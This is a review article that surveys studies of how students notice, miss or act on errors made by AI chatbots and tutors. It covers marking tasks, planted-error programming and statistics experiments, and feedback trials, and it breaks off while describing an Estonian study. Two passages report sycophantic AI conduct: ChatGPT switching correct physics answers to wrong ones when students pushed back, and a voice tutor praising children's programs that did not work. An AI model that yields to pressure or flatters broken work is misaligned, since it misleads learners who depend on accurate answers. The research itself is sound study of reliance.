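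These students had the answer key, so they could find the errors without knowing any physics by comparing the chatbot's answers with the key. Many apparently didn't bother. Arguing with the chatbot would not have been a good substitute. The assignment had students tell ChatGPT their original answer whenever it differed from the chatbot's, and they could also ask further questions. Students reported that ChatGPT changed its answer 41 times, 34 of them from right to wrong.

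Krupp and colleagues gave 27 university students, mostly in physics and related subjects, four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad and let them use GPT-3.5 without warning them about its limits. The students could rate each reply as good, neutral or bad, and did so for 165 of 272 prompts. Two physicists judged about 22% of the replies correct. Students rated 91% of the correct replies and 57% of the incorrect ones as good, though some may have meant that a reply was useful, not that it was right. The problems were also too hard for most of the students, who averaged about one point out of 12, so having studied physics did not mean they could check these answers.

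The following table puts these results beside the Duke study. The values of d' and c are calculated here from the published rates.

| | Share of answers wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Oca | 50% | 8% | 79% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Ding and colleagues | 15% | 55% | 96% | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| Krupp and colleagues | 78% | 57% | 91% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

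The 2023 students were somewhat worse than the Duke students at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the two groups differed more in c. The 2023 students leaned heavily towards accepting answers, while the Duke students leaned slightly towards rejecting them. Public experience of chatbot errors since 2023 may have contributed to this difference, but so may the tasks. The Duke students only had to judge answers, whereas the 2023 students were trying to regain marks or solve hard problems in 30 minutes.

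### Other subjects

Good evidence from outside science and maths is scarce, especially for adolescents. The University of Warwick's *Distinguishing fact from fiction* describes coursework in which second-year economics and management students judged the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers for marks. Only 20% identified the hallucinations, though stronger students did better. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (2026), 639 participants looked for 12 planted errors in AI-assisted writing, including invented citations and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. They caught 53.9% on average. The best of four experimental groups caught 61.2%, and the other three about 51% to 53%.

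Errors seem likely to go unnoticed in history answers, because a false detail can fit the story as well as a true one. In an example from Education Week (2024), a chatbot said that an unknown British soldier fired the first shots of the American Revolution and reported two or three British deaths in the skirmish. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died there, but neither claim sounds odd to a pupil who hasn't studied the event. *DoYouTrustAI* (2025) presents a classroom tool with which school pupils judge whether an AI-written biography of a historical figure is accurate or deliberately misleading.

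*Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, an unfinished University of Michigan study by Bakhtiari and Girouard, has early results for children and young teenagers aged 7 to 14. The researchers show them two statements and ask which speaker made an error. The speakers are pairs of chatbots, doctors or other adults. With 149 of a planned 288 responses collected, younger children picked out the error less often than older ones. The errors appear to be grammatical, though, so the children can find them without knowing anything about the topic.

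### The effect of being told to look

Ding and colleagues warned their students that answers could be wrong and Krupp and colleagues did not, yet the two groups accepted nearly the same share of wrong answers. The studies differed in too many other ways to show that warnings are useless, but the result suggests that knowing errors are possible is not enough to make students search for them. A marking task, unlike a general warning, makes students consider whether each answer is wrong. Students can catch errors at a far lower rate when they have to report a tutor's errors on their own initiative, about 15% in one experiment.

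Marking tasks also change how many errors a student should expect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for deciding how suspicious to be. A student should reject an answer only if the signs she sees are at least β* times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. In simplified form,

β* = (share of answers right / share wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right answer / cost of accepting a wrong one)

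If half the answers are wrong and both mistakes are equally bad, β* is 1, and a student should reject any answer that looks more likely wrong than right. If only 5% are wrong, β* rises to 19. Someone with a d' of 2.2, the figure for the Duke students, would then do best by rejecting fewer than 1% of right answers and accepting about 59% of wrong ones. So a student could accept 8% of wrong answers in a survey and more than half at home without becoming less skilled or careful. But if accepting a wrong drug dose is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, β* is 1 even when only 5% of answers are wrong.

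The Duke figures are also a poor guide to novices, since the survey included only students with relevant coursework. A novice is probably more like the pupils who could not solve the robot's problem, whose d' was 0.7. If 5% of answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, a novice following the rule would reject almost nothing, because she would rarely notice strong enough evidence of an error. Examining the answer more closely won't help her much unless she has something to check it against.

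## What students do with chatbot answers while solving problems

Students solving a problem have less reason to check a chatbot's answer closely than students who only have to mark it. In one programming experiment, students solving problems adopted 86% of the wrong answers they received. But in a field study of quizzes, students ignored more than a third of the correct and relevant help ChatGPT gave them.

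### A programming task with planted errors

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) designed a task to observe reliance directly. Fifty undergraduates with some Python experience solved 14 programming problems, and a chatbot recommended a solution to each. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that eight were right and six (43%) were wrong, with mistakes such as a faulty loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Students could ask follow-up questions, which GPT-3.5 answered. The pilot study reports which factors were associated with reliance, but not how often students adopted wrong answers.

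Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, gave 432 undergraduates at the University of Florida 14 short pieces of Python code and asked them what each would output. The chatbot set-up and the mix of right and wrong recommendations were the same as in the smaller study, and neither paper mentions a warning about errors. Students adopted 86% of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 2.4% of the right ones. On average, they correctly accepted or rejected the recommendation on 8.6 of the 14 problems, compared with eight for someone who accepted every recommendation.

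Those rates give a d' (how well students told right answers from wrong ones) of about 0.9 and a c (their bias towards accepting or rejecting answers, where negative means accepting) of about −1.5. These students leaned much more strongly towards accepting answers than students in any of the marking tasks, including those in which physics students accepted over half of ChatGPT's mistakes.

When students did reject a wrong recommendation, they gave the right output about nine times in ten, judging by the averages in the paper. Most of them had probably traced the code themselves, since a student acting on a vague suspicion would often have given a different wrong answer.

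The 86% may be somewhat too high as a measure of the chatbot's influence. The researchers counted a recommendation as accepted whenever the student's final answer matched it, even if the student would have made the same mistake unaided. No group worked without the chatbot to show how often that happens. Students received course credit for taking part, so a wrong answer probably had little consequence for them.

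### When students know more than the chatbot

The chatbot in Florida was wrong far more often than a current one would be on short Python problems. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, used real answers from GPT-4o, though they made sure some were wrong. They told master's students at a German university about the experimental setting, then gave them a multiple-choice test twice. One group never saw GPT-4o's answers, another saw them only on the first attempt, and another only on the second. Each question had four options to mark true or false, and GPT-4o gave a verdict on every option, along with an explanation.

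The researchers ran the experiment with 36 students in a visual data analysis course and 34 in a computer vision course. GPT-4o marked 10% of the options incorrectly in the first course and 16% in the second. The students who worked alone before seeing GPT-4o's answers give the clearest comparison.

| | Students alone | Same students with GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual data analysis (11 students)** | 81% | 85% | 90% |
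| **Computer vision (9 students)** | 95% | 94% | 84% |

In visual data analysis, copying every answer from GPT-4o would have raised these students' scores by nine points, and their scores rose by between four and five. In computer vision, copying would have lowered their scores by more than ten points, and they fell by one. The students seem to have adopted more of GPT-4o's answers in the subject where it scored higher than they did, as calibrated students would.

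The groups are too small for firm conclusions. Under the researchers' preferred statistical test, showing students the answers had no significant effect in either course, though the gain in visual data analysis came close (p = 0.058). Stamatakis and colleagues suggest that chatbot answers may harm students who already know the subject well, but their evidence from this group is that two of nine students' scores fell. The computer vision students who saw the answers on their first attempt scored lower than those who did not (86% against about 93%), but there were only nine of them, and they may have been weaker to begin with.

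### Finding out how accurate a chatbot is

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to doubt an unreliable chatbot after using it for a while. They had people discuss a series of questions with a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first of four experiments, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with the chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. The fifth tested whether students still took its side. The students knew that the study involved some deception but not what it was.

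Across the experiments, people learned to tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive. The questions were too hard for people to work out the chatbot's accuracy themselves. A separate group of 90 undergraduates averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

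Feedback on most schoolwork falls somewhere between these extremes, and students get it sooner for code than for explanations of concepts. If a chatbot is usually right, students will not learn which of its answers to doubt, even from quick feedback.

### What happened in 315 quiz conversations

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations that 182 students had with ChatGPT-4 in introductory maths, physics, chemistry, economics and public health courses at Johns Hopkins University in autumn 2023. The students had spent eight weeks in study groups led by other students. In weeks 9 to 11, ChatGPT-4 replaced their peers for the first half-hour of each session while they worked on a short quiz. Each conversation concerned one quiz question. The paper doesn't mention students being told to look for errors.

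GPT-4o then labelled each conversation for whether ChatGPT's replies were factually correct, whether they addressed the student's question and whether the student followed them. Teaching assistants graded the final answers. ChatGPT was wrong in 17.8% of the conversations.

| ChatGPT's replies | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong |
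|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct and relevant** | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| **Correct but off the point** | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| **Wrong** | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

(A note in the paper gives 46 conversations in which students followed correct but irrelevant advice and failed. The paper's table gives 1, and only that figure makes the total 315.)

Zheng and colleagues call the 66 cases in the top row "failed application" because the student followed good advice and still got the problem wrong. They call the 46 cases where the student ignored good advice and got the problem wrong "inappropriate self-reliance". The 39 cases in the middle row often began with a poor question. One student asked whether "this" could be solved with L'Hôpital's rule without giving the problem, and ChatGPT could only reply with a request for it.

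In 182 conversations (the study also had 182 students), the final answer was wrong. In only 13 of these (7%) had the student followed wrong advice. In another 112 (62%), ChatGPT had given correct and relevant help that the student misapplied (66) or ignored (46). So most of the wrong answers would have remained even if students had spotted every false statement. A general warning to distrust ChatGPT would not have helped the students who misapplied good advice, and might have led more students to ignore it.

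In one example from the paper, a student asked ChatGPT for the formula relating heat to entropy, and it correctly replied that the change in entropy is the heat divided by the temperature. The student had not known to ask about units, and she divided 100 by 20, apparently leaving the temperature in Celsius, instead of by 293, the temperature in kelvin. The instructions to GPT-4o defined a correct reply as one that was true, even if it did not solve the quiz question. Students who "followed correct advice" therefore often had only part of the solution and had to supply the rest.

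The labels are also less reliable than they look in the table. The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgments on fewer than 30 conversations, and the two agreed a little over 85% of the time. Only 56 conversations were labelled wrong, so if one in ten correct conversations were mislabelled, that would account for about half of the 56. Such errors may be why students who followed "wrong" advice got the question right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for those who followed correct and relevant advice. Another reason may be that a single false statement was enough to label a whole conversation wrong.

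The study also had no comparison group without ChatGPT. Students who ignored correct, relevant advice got 43% of their questions right, while those who followed it got 50%. This small gap could mean that the advice was of little use, or that the students who ignored it needed it least.

Nearly half of the students (87) used ChatGPT for only one question, and 67% of them got it wrong. Among students who used it more than once, 54% of conversations ended in a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a bad first experience discouraged these one-time users from trying it again. But students may not have known during the session that they had failed, because teaching assistants did the grading. Weaker students may also have worked more slowly and run out of time.

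### Watching students in class

The quiz records do not show what students were trying to achieve or whether they checked ChatGPT's answers elsewhere. In *AI in the Classroom*, Taylor, Patel and colleagues (2026) observed 45 students across seven classes at the University of Leicester in early 2024, collected 114 screenshots of ChatGPT conversations and held focus groups with 35 of the students. The students were second-years, nearly all studying medicine, who worked in groups on questions about clinical cases. Most students used GPT-3.5. The researchers asked the students to watch a video about using chatbots well, but none did.

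Students used ChatGPT mainly when they were stuck, and they seldom compared its answers with another source. Many pasted in the workbook question and pasted the reply back into the workbook. They had a reason to hurry, since they could leave once they had completed the workbook and a tutor had reviewed it. The review also made checking less urgent, but many students said they used ChatGPT when studying alone, with nobody to review the answers.

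One student stopped comparing ChatGPT's answers with the lecture slides because they had matched "pretty much every time". Such comparisons are a sensible way to estimate ChatGPT's accuracy on topics the slides cover. But students used it most on questions the slides did not answer, where it may be less accurate and the earlier checks provide little evidence of its accuracy. The researchers give no error rate. They show one false statement, that the drug protamine binds reversibly, which students noticed only because the lecture had covered it.

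Like the graduate students Pal and colleagues interviewed, these students most needed a chatbot when they had no other help, and at those times they were least able to check its answers.

Asking a chatbot more questions does not always lead students to a correct explanation. In *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), high-school students used ChatGPT while investigating how sound from loudspeakers can hold up a styrofoam particle. Most groups took its answers as true. One group asked several questions to test whether the answers made sense, but its members knew almost nothing about waves and wrongly concluded that the lower speaker holds the particle up by pushing on it.

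Younger students may not ask a second question. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French students aged 14 and 15 six science problems to investigate with GPT-3.5. The students had to rate every answer they received, and researchers separately classed the answers as explanatory or as vague and superficial. Students gave one of the top two ratings on a three-point scale to 76% of the explanatory answers and 71% of the vague ones. Their average d', a measure of how well they told the two kinds apart, was 0.07, which is no better than chance.

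That result is less serious than it sounds because the researchers counted the middle rating, "general/incomplete", as approval, even though it fairly describes a vague answer. They also judged how well the answers explained the science and did not report how many were false, so these figures are not over-reliance rates.

Only 14 of the 63 students asked any follow-up questions, 22 in total, although they could ask as many as they liked. The researchers suggested an opening prompt for each problem, some of them deliberately poor. When students judged a prompt to be bad, they still used it 76% of the time. In the end, they explained the science correctly on about half of the problems.

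### Too much reliance or too little

In Zheng and colleagues' quiz study, students followed 54% of ChatGPT's wrong advice and rejected 38% of its correct and relevant advice. The first rate is close to the 52.1% over-reliance rate that Puppart and Aru found among Estonian school students. The students in the quiz study relied on ChatGPT both too much and too little, because they barely distinguished correct advice from wrong advice (d' of about 0.2, though mislabelling would lower this figure). Zheng and colleagues conclude that their students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, since more of them failed by ignoring correct advice (46) than by following wrong advice (13). But ChatGPT gave correct and relevant advice in 212 conversations and wrong advice in only 56, so students had many more chances to ignore correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

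Whether accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones does more harm depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If a chatbot gave 100 answers, five of them wrong, students with the Florida rates would adopt about four wrong answers and reject two right ones. Students with the Johns Hopkins rates would adopt about three wrong answers and reject 36 right ones. If they then did as well alone as the students in the study, they would get about 20 of those 36 questions wrong. With an accurate chatbot, the Florida students' habit of accepting nearly everything produces better homework. It looked so bad only because so many errors had been planted in the answers they saw.

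The tasks also differed. In Florida the chatbot recommended a complete answer that students only had to copy. At Johns Hopkins many students asked for a formula or the meaning of a term and then had to do the rest themselves, so they had more opportunity to ignore or misapply the advice. They had also just lost access to the human peers they were used to working with, and in 2023 many had little experience with ChatGPT. Students who have since used chatbots throughout their degree may well follow them more.

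Prior knowledge gives a student an answer of her own to compare with the chatbot's, which protects her from errors but can also lead her to dismiss good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. In three of the conditions with AI suggestions, the tutors gave a wrong answer more often than the public did when the AI's suggestion was right. Students with little knowledge have less to compare an answer with, which fits what Taylor and colleagues saw.

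Stakes probably matter too, but none of these studies varied them. In *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026), computing students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan ranked whom they would trust for help at two imaginary programming events. For the simpler event, they ranked AI tools second, after code they had written themselves, and the researchers conclude that trust depends on how complex a task is. But the harder event also had higher stakes, so the effects of complexity and stakes can't be separated. The rankings also record only what students say they would do. It is still unknown whether students check more carefully when the answer counts towards their degree.

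### Which students over-rely

Trust has been the most consistent predictor of how often students accept a chatbot's wrong recommendations. In the pilot, students who trusted the chatbot more at the end had adopted more of its wrong recommendations (r = 0.441). In the larger study, those who trusted it more had made fewer right choices about when to accept its recommendations (r = −0.42). Those students almost never rejected a right recommendation, so nearly all their mistakes came from accepting wrong ones, as in the pilot. But the same team used the same task in both studies, and because 43% of the recommendations were wrong, anyone inclined to accept advice was bound to do badly. With a reliable chatbot, the more trusting students might have made better choices than the others.

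It is also unclear whether trust led students to accept wrong answers. Both studies measured trust after the task, when students who had caught several mistakes would naturally trust the chatbot less. The pilot also measured trust in AI beforehand, but neither that nor anything else measured in advance significantly predicted over-reliance, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a modest effect. Pitts and colleagues describe a possible loop in which accepting bad advice increases trust and trust leads to more acceptance, but a single measurement at the end cannot show whether this happens.

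In the larger study, the quality of students' choices overall was almost uncorrelated with their self-rated programming knowledge (r = −0.04) and their "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking (r = 0.04). In the pilot, which the larger study exceeded nearly ninefold in number of students, those who scored higher on either measure made better choices overall (r = 0.37 for both), mainly by rejecting fewer right answers. Self-rated AI literacy made no direct difference in either study.

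Pitts and colleagues found in the larger study that trust was more strongly associated with poor choices among students who scored high on AI literacy or need for cognition. The effects were small, and p-values of 0.014 and 0.040 are weak evidence when four such interactions were tested. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition resisted the chatbot's arguments most. This does not show that they were better at telling when the chatbot was wrong, since resisting it is harmful when it is right.

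There is more evidence, from different kinds of study, that knowing the subject helps students judge answers. It helped the pupils who had already solved the robot's maths problem, and the results from Germany and the lab groups' difficulties with sound are consistent with this. Students' own estimates of their knowledge are much less useful. The French students who felt more confident about the topic beforehand were worse at judging ChatGPT's answers, as were those with more positive attitudes to AI. Teachers would learn more about which students are at risk from a short test than from asking students how much they know.

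Each of the other predictors comes from a single study. In the pilot, students who were more satisfied with the chatbot also tended to over-rely on it. Students were partly aware of their own habits, since those who said they had relied on it too readily tended to have done so (r = 0.355). At Leicester, groups that worked closely together used ChatGPT less and often debated its answers, while groups that talked little tended to copy them. In the quiz study, students whose prompts closely resembled the quiz question were more likely to follow ChatGPT's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This may be weak evidence about their character, because students who paste in the whole question get back an answer they can copy, unlike those who ask, for example, what entropy means.

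## What happens to learning when the tutor makes mistakes

A student who adopts a wrong answer loses a mark, but may or may not end up believing it. To find out, researchers have to plant or record a tutor's errors and then test what the students can do. Their results look contradictory. In one experiment, learners who saw planted errors scored less than half as well on the affected problems as learners who saw none. In another, learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than learners who got no feedback.

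### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in an online course similar to those on Coursera. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about whatever topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and web search as they saw fit. Each chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers asked participants to use it and paid a small bonus for reports. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account of the study from Stevens Institute of Technology, where Li works, doesn't name the model or give the share of replies that were wrong.

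On average, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. When they encountered one, they got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group that encountered no errors. The Duke engineering students, who had studied their subject and had to judge every solution, rejected 92% of the wrong ones.

The reporting rate probably understates how many errors learners overcame. They solved at least a quarter of the affected problems but reported only about 15% of the errors, so some must have reached the right answer without reporting anything. They may have noticed the error but not used the button to report it, or solved the problem their own way.

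Many learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That saves time for someone who knows statistics, but it works badly for learners whose prior knowledge is thin or mistaken. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew more than they did, and Li thinks the chatbot's confident, eloquent style encouraged this. Having a textbook and a search engine didn't help learners who saw no reason to check.

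Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, though they may simply have reported more replies of every kind.

Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics saw larger drops in their practice scores. A learner can miss an error and still solve the problem if she already knows a method that works, which may be why prior knowledge protected people's scores. The Stevens Institute of Technology study doesn't explain the larger drop among women. With only 177 participants, these group comparisons are less certain than the overall result.

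The practice scores are also an imperfect measure of learning, because learners could still use the misleading chatbot while they practiced. A learner who entered its wrong answer got the problem wrong whether or not she would have remembered the mistake a week later. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning that exposure to the errors was not fully random. Learners who asked the chatbot more questions may have seen more errors, and may have been weaker to begin with. Li and colleagues used a statistical method designed to estimate causal effects in such settings, and a gap of at least 30 points is hard to attribute to differences between learners alone.

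They conclude that undetected errors harmed both learning and self-efficacy, a learner's belief that she can do the work. The harm to self-efficacy could outlast the mistake. A student who carefully follows a wrong explanation and still can't solve the problems may decide that she is bad at statistics.

The harm may hardly show up in average scores. If errors affect five problems in 100 and lower scores on those by 35 points, the average score falls by less than two points. A drop that small could easily go unnoticed, even if all five problems tested the same idea and the student now misunderstands it.

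Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept and introducing them later, for instance when students prepare for a test. This would reduce the harm, but it would also deny many students help when they most want it. The team has since tested two changes to the chatbot's design in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026).

### Feedback that was always wrong

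*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered trial in which 252 learners worked on 12 maths problems. The researchers randomly assigned the learners to four groups, three of which received feedback from a language model, and measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

| Feedback | Learning gain compared with no feedback |
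|---|---|
| **All correct** | Significantly higher |
| **Half of it wrong** | No significant advantage reported |
| **All wrong** | Significantly higher |

Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused than those with no feedback, and spent longer on the problems. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was. Those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners who received only wrong feedback noticed the errors and learned by thinking harder about them.

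If so, the half-wrong group had the harder task, because distrusting all the feedback would have meant discarding the correct half. Real tutoring systems can be about this unreliable on hard tasks. The University of Wollongong describes a chatbot called SmartTest that gave inaccurate or misleading feedback at least once in 40% to 54% of its conversations about problem scenarios, and in 6% to 27% of those about simpler short-answer questions.

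The difference between the half-wrong and all-wrong groups could also be chance. Each group had only about 63 learners, and the researchers' summary of the trial gives no effect sizes. A significant gain in one group but not the other does not show that the two groups differed. The summary also contradicts itself about how useful learners found the feedback. In one place, learners rated the all-wrong feedback most useful, but in another, their ratings fell as errors increased.

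The study compared wrong feedback with no feedback, so even if the result is right, it doesn't show that wrong feedback is as good as correct feedback. A tutor that makes mistakes could easily be worse than an accurate one and still better than no tutor. Li and colleagues instead compared a chatbot that made errors with one that did not.

In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people practised high-school maths problems with different kinds of help, then answered similar questions without any. Those who saw wrong explanations from a language model learned more than those who saw only the correct answer, but less than those who saw correct explanations. The wrong explanations contained arithmetic errors and incorrect final answers. An explanation that gets 7 × 8 wrong can still show a student how to isolate x, which is the method they need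 for the next problem.

In an earlier experiment with 1,200 participants, Kumar and colleagues found that explanations helped most when people had tried the problem first. This may also partly explain why wrong feedback did so little harm in the trial by Steinbach and colleagues. Feedback usually comes after an attempt, so a student has something to compare it with. Many of Li's participants, by contrast, were asking for explanations of material they did not yet understand.

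### ChatGPT hints in 2023

An older result seems to show even more clearly that errors do little harm. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found that GPT-3.5's worked solutions to algebra and statistics problems were wrong 32% of the time. People who studied with ChatGPT's solutions still learned about as much as those who studied with hints from human tutors.

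But participants never saw the wrong solutions, because Bhandari checked every hint beforehand and the researchers dropped any question for which ChatGPT's answer or working was wrong. The experiment therefore compared correct ChatGPT solutions with human hints, and did not test how the incorrect 32% would have affected learning.

The participants were 274 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their median age group was 36 to 40. They answered three questions, practised on five more with or without hints, and then answered the original three again. Scores rose by 17 percentage points with ChatGPT's solutions, 12 with human hints and 2 with no hints. Only the ChatGPT group's gain was significantly larger than the no-hint group's, but the difference between the ChatGPT and human-hint groups was not significant (p = 0.416). The ChatGPT group also had more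 room to improve, rising from 44% to 61% while the human-hint group rose from 53% to 65%. *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023), an earlier pilot by the same researchers with 77 people, found larger gains with the human hints.

Pardos and Bhandari also tried to remove errors without a human checker by generating ten solutions to each problem and keeping the most common answer. This cut the error rate to between 0% and 2% in the three algebra courses but only to 13% in statistics. The method misses errors that the model makes repeatedly, as does asking a chatbot the same question again.

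### Mistakes that students know are mistakes

ChatGPT's hints in that experiment were worked examples, complete solutions that a student studies before or while solving similar problems. Researchers have long known that worked examples help beginners in subjects with set procedures, such as maths and physics. Some have also tested erroneous worked examples, which contain a deliberate mistake for the student to find, explain or correct.

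Examples that contain mistakes can help students learn. McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, compared middle-school pupils who explained and fixed mistakes in decimal problems with pupils who solved the problems themselves. The two groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards, but the pupils who had fixed mistakes did better a week later. The usual explanation is that students who work out why a step is wrong are less likely to take that step themselves. A student who has seen only correct solutions may learn the right method and still keep her old misconception.

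Whether students benefit from seeing errors depends on what they already know. In *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples*, Große and Renkl (2007) gave students a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. Students with good prior knowledge benefited from the mixture, but weaker students needed the errors pointed out.

When a chatbot makes an accidental error, unlike a deliberate one, nobody tells the student that it is there, asks her to explain it or shows her the right version afterwards. If she notices and corrects it, she may learn as much as she would from a deliberate error. According to Steinbach and colleagues, the all-wrong group did roughly that. If she doesn't notice it, she is studying a worked example of the wrong method.

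Teachers can make use of chatbot errors by having students teach the chatbot. In *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT* (2024), students taught programming to ChatGPT. The researchers recommend building in deliberate mistakes for students to correct, and suggest using a weaker version of ChatGPT because it gives them more to correct. A student acting as the teacher expects the chatbot to be wrong, so she has a reason to check what it says.

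### Which errors do the most harm

Wrong methods should do more lasting damage than wrong arithmetic, because a student who learns a wrong method will get every problem of that type wrong until somebody corrects her. The Hechinger Report describes a high-school maths experiment in which an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot solved only half the problems correctly. Its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time and its method 42%. According to PsyPost, most students asked for the answer and copied it, errors included, and were unprepared to solve similar problems on their own.

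The experiment can't show whether the chatbot's wrong methods caused the students' poor results afterwards. A second version of the chatbot, which acted as a tutor, did much less harm, but it differed from the first in two ways. The researchers had given it the correct solutions, so it made fewer errors, and they had designed it to avoid giving answers away. The second difference matters because students who copy perfect solutions without thinking may also learn very little. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test a chatbot that gives away answers and is always right.

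Indirect evidence suggests that errors were not the main problem in most studies of this period. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between studies using different model versions, although GPT-4 was clearly more accurate than GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that most of the tasks were easy enough for either model. If so, both models would have been right most of the time, and the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when a chatbot teaches a wrong method.

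Wrong feedback on a student's own work may be especially hard to recover from. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb. She may not know the form, or she may have misunderstood the context or overlooked the subject of the sentence. If the chatbot picks the wrong cause, she will practise the wrong thing, and the harm can build up over many sessions because it is hard for her to notice the mistake. The paper argues that harm could happen this way but has no data on what learners remember.

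Outside checks can limit the harm from a tutor's mistakes. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, followed 215 students in a US Python course in autumn 2025. When a student's program failed the instructor's tests, the student received a written hint from GPT-4o mini, an AI-generated test case meant to expose the bug, or no AI feedback. About a quarter of the AI's test cases were wrong and could mislead students, since even the instructor's correct solution failed them. Another 10% didn't expose the bug. The paper doesn't mention any warning to students that the feedback could be wrong.

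Despite these errors, students who received test cases were about as likely to reach a correct program as students with no AI feedback, though they may have needed slightly more attempts. They could resubmit as often as they liked, and the instructor's tests always showed whether the program worked. The written hints were much more reliable; another model, GPT-4.1, labelled only 2% of a sample incorrect. Students who received hints had more than twice the odds of eventually succeeding. The faulty test cases may therefore have deprived students of useful help without stopping them from finishing.

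Programs passed fewer tests when the AI's test case was wrong, but this may be because difficult problems and messy code produced both bad feedback and bad programs. Heickal and Lan did not measure what students remembered later.

A tutor can also leave a student with a misconception by failing to correct it. In the Scratch lessons that Jacobs and colleagues recorded, the voice tutor often praised programs that did not work. Nine of the 23 children said they trusted its answers to always be correct, even though they had been told otherwise in a video. The children corrected the tutor in only 4.4% of their remarks to it, and some of those corrections were about its tone or pace. One child complained to someone else in the room that the tutor, when told the program didn't run properly, said that was great. The researchers did not test what the children learned. Even when the tutor praises a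 broken program, though, a child can spot some errors by watching it run, such as a cat that doesn't walk in a square as intended.

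## Whether explaining how chatbots fail changes reliance

If the harm comes from errors that students don't notice, an obvious remedy is to tell them how chatbots go wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends this, arguing that people who understand a system's abilities and limits can better decide when to rely on it. It is also cheap, since a school only needs a page of text or a short film.

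Some older evidence seems encouraging but limited. Puppart and Aru cite Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who found that people with more background knowledge of AI tended to do less of both over-relying and under-relying on it. They also cite Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), who found that clinicians unfamiliar with machine learning were seven times as likely as very familiar ones to choose the treatment an AI system recommended. But people who know about AI differ from other people in many ways that could also affect their reliance, and the clinicians who followed more recommendations did not necessarily follow more bad ones.

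### A four-minute text for Estonian students

In October 2024, Puppart and Aru tested whether explaining how chatbots fail changes students' reliance on them. Ten of the 72 Estonian schools they contacted agreed to forward the invitation to their final-year students. Forty-two students completed the online study, and the researchers analysed the results of 36, all aged 18 or 19. Students saw a title that described the study as being about motivation in solving maths puzzles with ChatGPT's help, and they were not asked to look for errors.

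Each student first read one of two texts, assigned at random. The control text described what ChatGPT is and what it does well. The other, longer text began the same way, then explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts and listed typical failures. Screenshots showed ChatGPT putting numbers in the wrong order and describing an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. Students also read that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong, and that it can explain quantum physics but then fail a simple logic problem. The text ended with three tips: ask the question several times, ask for the reasoning and verify facts elsewhere. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

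They then solved eight puzzles for grades 7 and 8 from the Kangaroo maths competition. Each puzzle had a screenshot of a real GPT-4o answer beside it. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four other answers.

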